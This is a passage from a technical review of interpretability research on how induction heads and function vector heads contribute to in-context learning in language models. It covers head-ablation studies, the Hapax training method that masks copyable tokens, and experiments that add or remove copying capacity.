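Removing heads together also exposes much of the redundancy that single removals hide, although heads outside the group can still act as backups.

Removing a tenth of a model's heads is likely to make it worse whatever those heads do. The usual control is to remove an equal number of randomly chosen heads and see how much more damage removing the ranked group causes.

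Most of these studies use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average output over a set of reference texts. This keeps whatever the head adds on every text but removes what depends on the particular text, including anything the head copied from it. The average may be a poor substitute on texts of a different kind from the reference texts.

### What happened to task accuracy

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, the largest model in this line of work, with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. They estimated each head's importance by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, which approximates how much that loss would change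 without the head. Then they removed 10% of the heads at a time, starting with the least important, by setting their outputs to zero. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

In this experiment, Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of their importance to the tasks, least important first, rather than removing induction heads as a group. They separately scored the heads for prefix matching and found a small set with high scores, all in layer 31 or higher of the model's 64 layers. The total prefix-matching score of the remaining heads held up well as the least important 20% of heads were removed and began to fall steeply after 40%, so the heads that mattered for the tasks tended to be the ones that could do induction. The researchers claimed only an overlap, not a causal link.

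Some of their results are harder to reconcile with the idea that induction is essential. When they removed heads using one ranking shared by all 14 tasks, five-shot accuracy averaged 58% with 40% of the heads removed and 57% with 60% removed. Over that range the total prefix-matching score fell quickly. The model therefore lost part of its capacity for induction with almost no loss of accuracy, although its strongest induction heads may still have been in place at 60%. The shared ranking also transferred well to a set of maths problems, but less well to LAMBADA, their closest test to ordinary next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

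Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with an average from 500 samples of 3,000 tokens, assembled from a collection of written and spoken English in ten genres. As a control, they removed a random head from the same layer for each induction head, since heads in some layers matter more than heads in others.

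The main tasks used made-up patterns that the models could not have memorised. In the repetition task, the prompt labels strings of four letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise, and the model labels a new string. In the word-pair task, the model sorts pairs such as a fruit and an animal into four classes with arbitrary labels. Random guessing would score 50% on repetition and 25% on word pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 10 examples in the prompt for repetition and 20 for word pairs.

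| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | Top 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

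Removing ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its accuracy on the repetition task most of the way to chance, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 5 points. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as the accuracy with ten examples minus the accuracy with none. Removing 1% of the heads from Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without.

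They also ran a more selective test that left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind, which induction requires. In Llama-3-8B this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B it did more: accuracy on the repetition task fell to 61.2% with the top 3% of heads blocked, against 72.5% with those heads removed. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so a blocked head has to attend somewhere else, and it may have copied misleading tokens from there.

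*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* used a harsher removal on Qwen2.5 models, setting the outputs of all the induction heads to zero. On nested repeating patterns of random tokens, the performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed above it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did little harm.

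These studies all measured accuracy, either on tasks with worked examples or on synthetic sequences. A model could lose most of its skill at labelling letter strings and still predict the 500th token of a news article almost as well as before, so we can't convert the figures into induction heads' share of the fall in loss.

### Function vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching alone, so their groups may have included heads that help with few-shot learning in another way. The most likely candidates are function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues had independently described such encodings. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", these heads produce a vector that stands for something like "give the opposite". Adding this vector to a prompt without useful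 examples makes the model perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Their induction score is a prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once. The function vector score instead measures what a head does to the model's answer:

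1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, once as normal and once with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
4. Subtract the probability of the correct answer in the normal run from its probability in the altered run.

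If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt, and the replacement raises it to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. A head that encodes the task should score well because its average output restores information that the shuffling destroyed.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested the heads together. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function vector heads and added the sum to the model's hidden state a third of the way through its layers. On shuffled prompts, this recovered most of the accuracy the models had on correct prompts, except in Pythia 2.8B.

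The induction score measures where a head attends on meaningless text. The function vector score measures how much a head helps on few-shot tasks, which is close to what the researchers measured after removing heads. They guarded against the most obvious circularity by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing removals on 19 others. Even so, heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers have an advantage when the comparison is on few-shot accuracy, though not when it is on loss in ordinary text.

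### Why overlap confuses the comparison

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, so removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will also remove many function vector heads.

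When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and took the next one down. They did the same in reverse. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and compared the results with random removals.

The exclusion step protects about 20 heads from removal in Llama 2 7B but only one in Pythia 70M, because that model has just 48 heads. A head that serves both mechanisms stays in the model during both removals, so neither result includes its contribution. This is a sensible way to find out which mechanism matters more. To measure the total share of in-context learning that depends on heads capable of induction, it would be better to remove the shared heads as well and state that some of them do more than induction.

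### Few-shot accuracy and the score disagree

Without the exclusion step, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. Removing function vector heads hurt it even more, and by a wider margin in larger models. As the groups grew, the effects of removing induction heads and function vector heads became more similar, as one would expect if the two groups shared more and more heads.

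With the exclusion step, most of the damage from removing induction heads disappeared. In models above a billion parameters, removing them did about as much damage as removing random heads, whereas removing function vector heads still badly reduced accuracy. In Pythia 70M, the smallest of the 12 models, removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects.

The pattern was the reverse for the in-context learning score, again with the exclusion step. In the smallest models, removing either group did not have a clearly larger effect than removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the score more than removing function vector heads did, but the difference shrank as the models grew.

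The largest models in this comparison depend more on induction heads than on function vector heads for the fall in loss, but the difference shrinks as models grow. The removals don't show why. Weaker induction heads can't explain much of the change, since the strongest induction scores were about the same across sizes and the average among the top 2% of heads declined only slightly. Larger models might have more heads that match on meaning or copy whole words, which the removals would miss because heads were ranked using random tokens. They might also have more backup heads, or get more of the fall in loss from other mechanisms. The first two explanations would mean that the removals understate what induction in a broad sense contributes, while the third would mean that induction matters less in larger models.

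We also can't work out the induction heads' share of the score just from knowing that they affect it much more than another kind of head does. Suppose the score is 0.40 nats, and removing the induction heads lowers it to 0.30 while removing the function vector heads lowers it to 0.36. The induction heads have more than twice the effect of the function vector heads, but they account for only a quarter of the score. Yin and Steinhardt asked which kind of head matters more, and they did not turn their curves into shares.

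### Explaining the conflict over few-shot learning

Crosbie and Shutova called induction heads essential to few-shot learning, but Yin and Steinhardt found that large models barely need them. Part of the disagreement arises because some induction heads are also function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same kind of damage as Crosbie and Shutova until they stopped removing the heads that were both.

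The attention-blocking test is consistent with this explanation, even though it interfered only with the induction pattern. In those prompts, the tokens that followed earlier colons were the examples' labels, so a head that works out the task by reading the labels would also lose access to them, whether or not it does induction.

The tasks also differ. Labelling letter strings as "Foo" or "Bar" depends on finding a similar string earlier in the prompt and copying its label, which is close to the definition of loose induction. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include naming capitals and translating words, where the examples mostly show which of the model's existing skills to use. A large model could plausibly need induction heads for the letter strings and function vector heads for the capitals, but nobody has tested this by running the exclusion step on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks.

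### Heads that change over training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training in the Pythia models. Many heads that became strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, similar to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Heads that finished as strong induction heads had low function vector scores throughout training.

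They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone, with models learning this simpler mechanism early and some heads later switching to a more effective one. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is now divided. If so, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy.

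The induction heads present during the phase change are not quite the same set as those in the finished model. Removing the finished model's induction heads leaves in place any head that did induction early in training and then became a function vector head. If such heads produced part of the original jump in the in-context learning score, removing induction heads at the end of training would miss their contribution.

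### Which texts supplied the averages

Yin and Steinhardt computed the average outputs for their mean ablation on few-shot task prompts and also used them on ordinary text from the Pile, which is a weakness in the loss measurement. Few-shot prompts repeat the same layout in each example, so induction heads copy line breaks and other formatting. Their average outputs may therefore raise the probability of formatting tokens, which would be unhelpful in the middle of a news article.

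To check their method, they repeated the removals, replacing each head's output with either zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head. The findings held, but these checks covered only few-shot accuracy.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* supplies part of the missing comparison. Its researchers used averages from natural text, applied at every position, for the loss measurements and averages from few-shot prompts for few-shot learning. They otherwise followed Yin and Steinhardt's method, including the exclusion step. All three of their 3-billion-parameter models showed the same split between the score and few-shot learning that Yin and Steinhardt found, so the choice of averages doesn't seem to explain the direction of Yin and Steinhardt's result.

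The choice of average could still have affected the size of the effect. Neither study tried both kinds of average on one model, and the two used different models and test texts. The in-context learning score is probably less affected by this choice than the loss is, because an unhelpful constant is likely to raise the loss by a similar amount at tokens 50 and 500, and subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the increase.

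### The rise in loss at every position

The October 2026 study also gives the rise in loss at each position in a 4,096-token context, which shows where in a text each kind of head is useful.

Each of the three models (ordinary, grown by copying layers, and looped) has 36 layers of 16 heads, or 576 heads. The plots show the effect of removing 51 of these heads (9%).

In all three models, as already described for the ordinary one, removing function vector heads did steady damage across the text, while removing induction heads did more damage at later tokens. This makes sense if a few dozen tokens are enough to identify the kind of text, while the number of earlier passages a head could copy from keeps growing. In the grown and looped models, though, removing induction heads eventually did more damage than removing function vector heads. The table shows which removal did more damage on each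 measure, excluding the first few tokens.

| Model | Loss early in the text | Loss late in the text | In-context learning score | Few-shot performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Function vector heads | Function vector heads | Induction heads | Function vector heads |
| Grown | Function vector heads | Induction heads | Induction heads | Function vector heads |
| Looped | Function vector heads | Induction heads | Induction heads | Function vector heads |

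In the ordinary model, the design closest to most language models in use, the kind of head that looks more important for using context therefore depends on whether we use the score or the loss late in the text.

The score also stops at token 500 in these models, but about 88% of the positions in a 4,096-token context come after token 512. The effect of removing induction heads was still growing there, so the measured share may understate what these heads contribute to long documents.

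The grown model shows why researchers should remove heads in groups. The study traced the model's twelve strongest induction heads back through the copying to only four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the twelve to just two. The copies trained separately after each duplication, but heads with a common ancestor are likely to do similar work, so removing just one of them would probably reveal very little.

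For the looped model, the researchers counted each pass through a shared layer separately, so they could remove a head on the first pass and keep it on the second. As a result, 9% of that model's heads does not correspond to 9% of its head parameters.

The researchers trained one model of each of the three designs at each size, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gaps between designs. At 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the effect of removing function vector heads, relative to the ordinary model, varied between designs and sizes. Each removed group had 51 heads, but the researchers count only the top 2%, or 12 heads, as the strongest of either kind, so much of each group consists of heads with middling scores. The researchers ran random controls for the score, using 16 random sets of heads, and for few-shot performance, but the position curves include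 no random removals for comparison.

The same study found that in all three designs the score declined over the rest of training after the phase change, because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the score stayed constant after the phase change. The first saved snapshot of the 3-billion-parameter models comes after about 4.7 billion tokens, around the end of the window Olsson and colleagues describe. Because the score declined, an ablation at the end of training measures the heads' share of a smaller score than the one formed during the phase change. That share could rise or fall over training even if the heads' contribution in nats stayed the same.

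### MLP blocks can matter as much

All of these comparisons are between heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, also compared heads with MLP blocks. In each of eight small open models, he set the output of the head with the highest induction score to zero and measured how much worse the model became at completing a repeated synthetic sequence. He then compared this effect with that of 24 random heads. It stood out clearly in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M and only just in Pythia-410M, and it was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models.

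Saldaña Ulloa then removed the whole MLP block in the same layer instead of the head, and the damage was similar or greater. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. He therefore claims only that induction circuits are causally involved in this kind of copying, not that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

Since an MLP block can't look up earlier tokens, removing it probably does damage for more general reasons, such as later layers losing output that they use for many purposes. Bansal and colleagues also found that removing MLP blocks hurt OPT-66B more than removing heads. Accuracy with no examples stayed level until they had removed about 20% of the blocks, while accuracy with examples began to drop sharply at about 10%.

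This makes it harder to treat the damage from removing a component as that component's share of the model's ability. If removing the induction heads destroyed 70% of a model's copying ability and removing one MLP block destroyed 80%, both figures could be correct even though they add up to more than 100%. Removing random heads doesn't control for this, since an MLP block is far larger than a head. A better check is whether a removal damages only what the component should affect. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the top induction head in Pythia-160M barely changed the gap in loss between real words and impossible letter strings, which was 4.32 bits per byte before the removal and 4.36 after.

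### The largest and newest models tested on loss

Llama 2 7B appears to be the largest model with a published result for how removing induction heads affects the in-context learning score. For the larger models InternLM2-20B and OPT-66B, only the effect on task accuracy has been published. Llama 2 7B is about half the size of the largest model in which Olsson and colleagues observed the phase change. It is also a slightly awkward test case because its function vector scores were unusually low, which Yin and Steinhardt think may be due to differences in architecture.

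The newest models in which the effect of removing heads has been measured by loss appear to be the 3-billion-parameter models from the October 2026 study. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, about a third as many as each Pythia model. In Pythia, function vector heads were still getting stronger at the end of training, so training the 3-billion-parameter models for longer might have shifted the balance further towards these heads.

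Nobody has measured the loss in bigger models, and limited compute no longer explains why. Measuring the score for one group of heads takes a single pass over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, about 5 million predictions. Crosbie and Shutova have already built the tools to remove induction heads from a 20-billion-parameter model.

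## Training models without the incentive to copy

Researchers have to intervene during training to see how a model would have developed if it had never learned to copy. Removing heads from a finished model can't show this, because training without copying might have produced other ways of using the context.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Kerem Şahin and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised) introduces Hapax, a training method that removes the incentive to copy. A Hapax model trains on ordinary text, but the loss leaves out tokens that an induction head could predict correctly. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

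### The masking rule

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all positions in the text. Hapax leaves copyable positions out of that average. A position is copyable if its token and the token before it form a pair that has already appeared in the same context. For a context of tokens x_1, x_2, …, x_T, the copyable positions are

M = { j : (x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some i with 1 < i < j }

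and the model trains on

loss = −(1/|U|) · Σ_{t in U} ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where U is the set of all other positions and |U| is their number. The model still reads the tokens at copyable positions and can use them to predict later tokens, but its own predictions at those positions have no effect on training.

In the sentence "The owner of the shop met Mr Dursley, and Mr Dursley left at the end of the day", with each word and punctuation mark treated as one token, the rule masks only the second "Dursley", because "Mr Dursley" has appeared before, and the "the" before "day", because "of the" has appeared before. The second "Mr" and "left" still count towards the loss because "and Mr" and "Dursley left" are new pairs. An induction head would predict a comma instead of "left", because a comma followed the first "Dursley", and that mistake would increase the loss.

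The rule masks 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens in the training data (31.7%), which is a part of the Pile cut into contexts of 2,048 tokens. This share is well below the 60% that Godey and Artzi reported for single repeated tokens in FineWeb-Edu, but it still overstates how often a model needs to copy, because pairs such as "of the" recur in almost any long passage and a model can predict them without looking back.

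The rule also misses near-copies. The tokenizer has separate tokens for "National" with and without a leading space, so a repeat that differs only in the space doesn't count. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter variant that masks a position if both tokens of the pair resemble those of an earlier pair. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and deliberately set a low threshold of 0.3. The vectors for the two versions of "National" have a similarity of 0.84. The strict variant masks 52.5% of tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that it also removes training signal unrelated to copying.

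Before settling on masking, they tried to block induction more directly. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. When they reset the parameters of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters developed about three times as many strong prefix-matching heads as usual. Models seem to learn some way of copying as long as it lowers the loss.

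### The models and the controls

The main comparison is between a normal model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 attention heads. Şahin and colleagues trained both from scratch for 19,900 updates, with the settings of the Pythia models and the same random seed. The strict variant had the same size and schedule.

A Hapax model learns from fewer positions than a normal one, which could make it worse for reasons unrelated to copying. The researchers therefore also trained a control model, leaving out the same number of positions in each context but picking them at random. Because compute was limited, they trained it for only 5,000 updates, which is long enough to cover the period when copying emerges.

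The main results come from a single seed. The researchers repeated the normal and Hapax runs with two more seeds, for 18,000 updates each, on different hardware and with a different number format. They also trained a normal and a Hapax model with 2.8 billion parameters each on 52.4 billion tokens. The patterns were similar in all the runs, but 2.8 billion parameters is still small, and each of the larger models was trained only once.

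### How much copying disappeared

To test copying, the researchers gave the models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and checked whether the model predicted the 25th. At update 5,000, the normal model was right 93.7% of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5%, and the Hapax model 13.3%. The Hapax model's low accuracy therefore depends on which positions the mask covers, not just how many.

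Hapax greatly weakens copying but doesn't remove it. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's, and the strict variant's was 89% lower. If the normal model was still at about 94%, the Hapax model had reached roughly 30%, so it probably got better at copying random tokens after update 5,000, even though its training didn't directly reward this.

The Hapax model also had fewer induction heads. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head did so in the Hapax model, and it took about 1,800 updates to get there. Some prefix matching may develop because previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as assembling words from their pieces, and later heads can then use their output. Feeding output from a layer with a previous-token head into an untrained model raised that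 model's highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122.

The heads that remain often do the opposite of copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. The training objective encourages this because it counts only positions where a previously seen pair does not repeat. At those positions, the model can reduce its loss by finding the token that induction would suggest and lowering its probability.

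### Few-shot accuracy with and without the answer in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 few-shot tasks that require something other than copying, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural, or translating a word. Each prompt contained five worked examples. In tasks with only a few possible answers, the correct one often appears among the examples by chance, so a model can do fairly well by repeating labels from the examples. The researchers therefore ran every task again with examples whose answers all differed from the correct one. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

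| Model | Correct answer may appear in the prompt | Correct answer kept out of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 billion | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| Hapax, 1 billion | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Strict variant, 1 billion | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Normal, 2.8 billion | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| Hapax, 2.8 billion | 25.2 | 30.3 |

At 1 billion parameters, the normal and Hapax models differed significantly on 22 tasks when the answer could appear in the prompt, and the Hapax model was better on 13 of them. When the answer could not appear in the prompt, they differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the Hapax model was better on 26.

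Removing the correct answer from the examples penalises a model that tends to repeat labels, but it helps a model that has learned to avoid them. When the researchers did this on a sentiment task, the normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the Hapax model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8% and the larger Hapax model's rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. Removing the answer doesn't improve a model's understanding, so much of the Hapax models' gain probably comes from avoiding the labels in the examples.

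Tasks with many possible answers give a fairer comparison, because the answer rarely appears among the examples in either version. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, the 1-billion-parameter Hapax model scored about 40% and the normal model about 30% in both versions. On eight translation tasks, the Hapax model scored 6.1% and the normal model 4.3%. Both models are weak, and the translation scores are very low. Still, the Hapax model did at least as well as the normal model despite lacking most of that model's capacity for induction, and its few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time in training.

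Function vector heads also formed in the Hapax model. As in ordinary models, removing them hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Yin and Steinhardt had suggested that induction might help function vector heads form. If so, this doesn't require a sudden and widespread rise in induction heads, although the Hapax model's weaker prefix matching might still have helped. That explanation is less plausible for the strict variant, which hardly copied at all but nearly matched the normal model on naming capitals (29.1% against 29.6%). The strict variant was clearly worse on most other kinds of task, though not on translation.

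The two models also seem to organise few-shot learning differently. In the normal model, removing the top two previous-token heads cut accuracy to nearly zero. Accuracy fell less in the Hapax model, and less still in the strict variant.

### Where the jump in the score comes from

The most important result on induction heads' share of the fall in loss concerns the in-context learning score. Şahin and colleagues tracked the score through training, first on all positions and then only on texts in which neither token 50 nor token 500 was copyable.

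On all positions, the normal model's score made the usual jump. In the two extra runs, it peaked at 0.45 nats at update 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. The Hapax model's score stayed near zero until about update 1,800 and then fell below zero, so its loss at token 500 became higher than at token 50. On non-copyable positions, the normal model's score did not jump, and the two models' scores did not differ significantly.

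The sudden rise in the score therefore comes from copyable positions. This can happen even if neither model gets better at predicting them as the text goes on. Suppose, for example, that 10% of positions are copyable at token 50 and 30% at token 500, since a longer text has more pairs to repeat.

| | Token 50 | Token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at non-copyable positions, both models | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
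| Loss at copyable positions, normal model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Loss at copyable positions, Hapax model | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Average loss, normal model | 3.21 | 2.76 | 0.45 |
| Average loss, Hapax model | 3.51 | 3.66 | −0.15 |

The normal model scores 0.45 because there are more copyable tokens, which it predicts easily, at position 500 than at position 50. The Hapax model scores below zero because it predicts those tokens badly. Both models gain 0.1 nats on non-copyable tokens, so the Hapax model's negative score doesn't mean that a longer context makes it worse at predicting new material.

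This split has a weakness because it depends on the token that came next. The non-copyable set includes every case in which induction would have given the wrong answer and none in which it would have been right. Wrong copies raise a normal model's loss there, as in the "Mrs Potter" example, and this could cancel out a gain from another mechanism that formed at the same time. The Hapax model should make few such mistakes, and its score on these positions did not jump either. A large hidden gain therefore seems unlikely, at least in models of this size.

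Many of the looser matching heads' predictions would fall in the non-copyable set, because the exact pair has not appeared before. The lack of a jump there suggests that loose matching contributed little to the phase change in these models. Loose matching could still have developed gradually, since the score on non-copyable positions isn't fixed at zero. The models are also far smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in which Olsson and colleagues found their examples.

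The split also sorts positions, not mechanisms. Even if the whole jump happens at copyable positions, induction heads may not have produced all of it, because a concept induction head that copies whole words would lower the loss at many of the same positions. Measuring the heads' own contribution would require removing them and measuring the score again, which Şahin and colleagues didn't do.

### What the validation losses show

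At update 5,000, the average loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the randomly masked model and 3.76 for the Hapax model. Leaving a random 31.7% of positions out of training therefore raised the loss by only 0.03 nats. The Hapax model's loss was 1.09 nats higher than the normal model's, and nearly all of that difference must come from which positions its training left out.

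Hapax gives a model an incentive to avoid copying, so 1.09 nats can't be read simply as the value of induction heads. Suppose that only "Dursley" has followed "Mr" so far in a text, and that it follows the next "Mr" 60% of the time. In normal training, the best prediction gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.6. Under Hapax, the position counts toward the loss only when another name follows, so the model does best by giving "Dursley" a probability of zero and dividing everything among the other names.

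In practice the probability won't reach zero, but it can get very low. Suppose a model that copies well gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.6, a model that can't copy gives it 0.05, and a Hapax model gives it 0.005. Their losses when "Dursley" does follow are 0.5, 3.0 and 5.3 nats. Of the 4.8-nat gap between the Hapax model and the copying model, 2.5 nats come from being unable to copy and 2.3 from suppressing the repeat.

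Besides having heads that suppress repeated tokens, the Hapax models show signs of this avoidance in their outputs. Şahin and colleagues found that the Hapax model became less likely to continue a repeated Wikipedia passage correctly as training went on. When they asked it to pick the first of three listed items, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the normal model and 33% for random guessing.

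The gap of 1.09 nats probably overstates how much copying reduces loss, since it includes this penalty. It also includes the effect of every mechanism that would have learned from copyable positions, not just induction heads. However, the Hapax model had a lower loss than the normal model at non-copyable positions, at both token 50 and token 500, so the overall gap is smaller than the gap at copyable positions alone.

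The Hapax model's average loss is 1.09 nats higher than the normal model's. If the two models were equally good at non-copyable positions, and 31.7% of the held-out positions were copyable, the Hapax model's loss at copyable positions would have to be about 3.4 nats higher. The normal model would then typically give the correct token there about 30 times as much probability. Since the Hapax model does better at non-copyable positions, the true ratio is probably higher.

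Copyable positions make up 31.7% of all positions, but their share of the loss depends on the model. Suppose the normal model's loss at these positions is 1.0 nat, because repeated text is easy to predict. They then contribute about 0.32 nats to its average loss of 2.67, or 12%. For a Hapax model whose loss there is 3.4 nats higher, they contribute about 1.4 of 3.76, or 37%. Both percentages are shares of total loss, not of in-context learning.

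A fairer mask would exclude every position where the current token has appeared before, regardless of which token comes next. Induction would then have no earlier match to copy from at the positions included in the loss, so training would neither reward nor penalize copying. But if the Pile resembles FineWeb-Edu, this mask would remove more than half of the training positions, and the remainder would be weighted towards the start of each context and towards rare words.

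### Giving the model a separate way to copy

A model can also copy without relying on induction heads if another part of it does the copying. Godey and Artzi's models allow a test of this because they have an added copying component. Correct copies still lower the loss, but attention heads no longer have to produce them.

The component attends to earlier positions much as an attention head does, and its attention on a position counts as probability for the token there. If "Dursley" occurs at three earlier positions with attention of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the component gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.6. The final prediction is a mixture:

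p = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary + λ · p_copy, with λ = c · (1 − s)

Here p_ordinary is the model's usual prediction and p_copy is the component's. The model sets c, which controls how much to copy, and s, which lets the component fall back on the usual prediction when no earlier token fits. Training uses the ordinary loss on p, with no extra reward for copying.

Godey and Artzi counted the induction heads in their 1.7-billion-parameter models using a prefix-matching test with a threshold of 0.3. On sequences of 128 tokens, models with the component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the component usually concentrated induction in one very strong head.

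The models with the component also copied better. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, they copied the repeated half almost perfectly, while the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on it, worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly among all tokens. So the number of induction heads in a model depends partly on whether it has other ways to copy, and a low count doesn't mean that the model makes little use of repetition.

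The modified models' average loss fell, whereas the Hapax models' rose. In the 135-million-parameter models, adding the component lowered the loss from 2.794 to 2.763 nats. Godey and Artzi trained three seeds of each design at this size, and the improvements were at least 15 times as large as the variation between seeds. A model with fewer induction heads can have a much higher loss or a slightly lower one, depending on why it has fewer.

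The gain of 0.031 nats is much smaller than the 1.09 nats in the Hapax experiment because the ordinary model could already copy, so the component had only the remaining errors to correct. Most of this gain did not come from copying. When Godey and Artzi let the component make predictions but blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the network, the loss was 2.786 and about three quarters of the gain disappeared. The component did not help in models that read single bytes, which lose little of the signal in the output layer because their vocabulary has only 257 symbols.

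The component made a bigger difference later in a text, well past the positions that the score compares. On documents of 16,000 tokens, four times the training context, the average loss of the modified 1.7-billion-parameter models kept falling and reached about 1.9 nats at the end, while the loss of every ordinary model began to rise after about 1,000 tokens.

### Giving the model extra practice at copying

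In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether training that strengthens induction heads improves in-context learning on few-shot tasks by inserting short copying exercises into the training text. In the first version, each exercise was a run of 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same run again. A second version repeated the run backwards, as a control for the direction of copying, and a third used one of the two orders at random.

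Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, with 1,024 tokens of context and three seeds per condition. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural texts, and that share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and tokens per update, so the exercises replaced some natural text, and any benefit had to outweigh that loss.

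At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear about two or three layers earlier, and slightly more heads did induction. At 1 billion parameters, the result reversed. Among the strongest heads in each layer, Sabry and Belz counted 12 with a positive induction score in the ordinary model and 6 in the model trained with forward-copying exercises. The ordinary model's early peaks were also higher. Their summary, that the exercises reliably increase induction-head activity, doesn't fit their largest model.

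More induction did not improve few-shot learning at any model size. On 14 standard benchmarks, the averages differed by only a few tenths of a point, for example 24.3% against 24.2% at 1 billion parameters. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the exercises made little difference at the smaller sizes, and the ordinary model was clearly best at 1 billion.

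The exercises also raised the average loss on natural text. Based on the perplexities Sabry and Belz report (perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss), forward copying raised it by about 0.17 nats for the smallest model, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.06 for the largest. Some of this increase comes from the models seeing less natural text.

To test whether the induction heads contributed to performance, Sabry and Belz set the output of the strongest one in each layer to zero and compared the effect with that of removing one random head per layer. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks, relative to the same model with all its heads.

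| Model size | Ordinary training: induction heads removed | Ordinary training: random heads removed | Forward copying: induction heads removed | Forward copying: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

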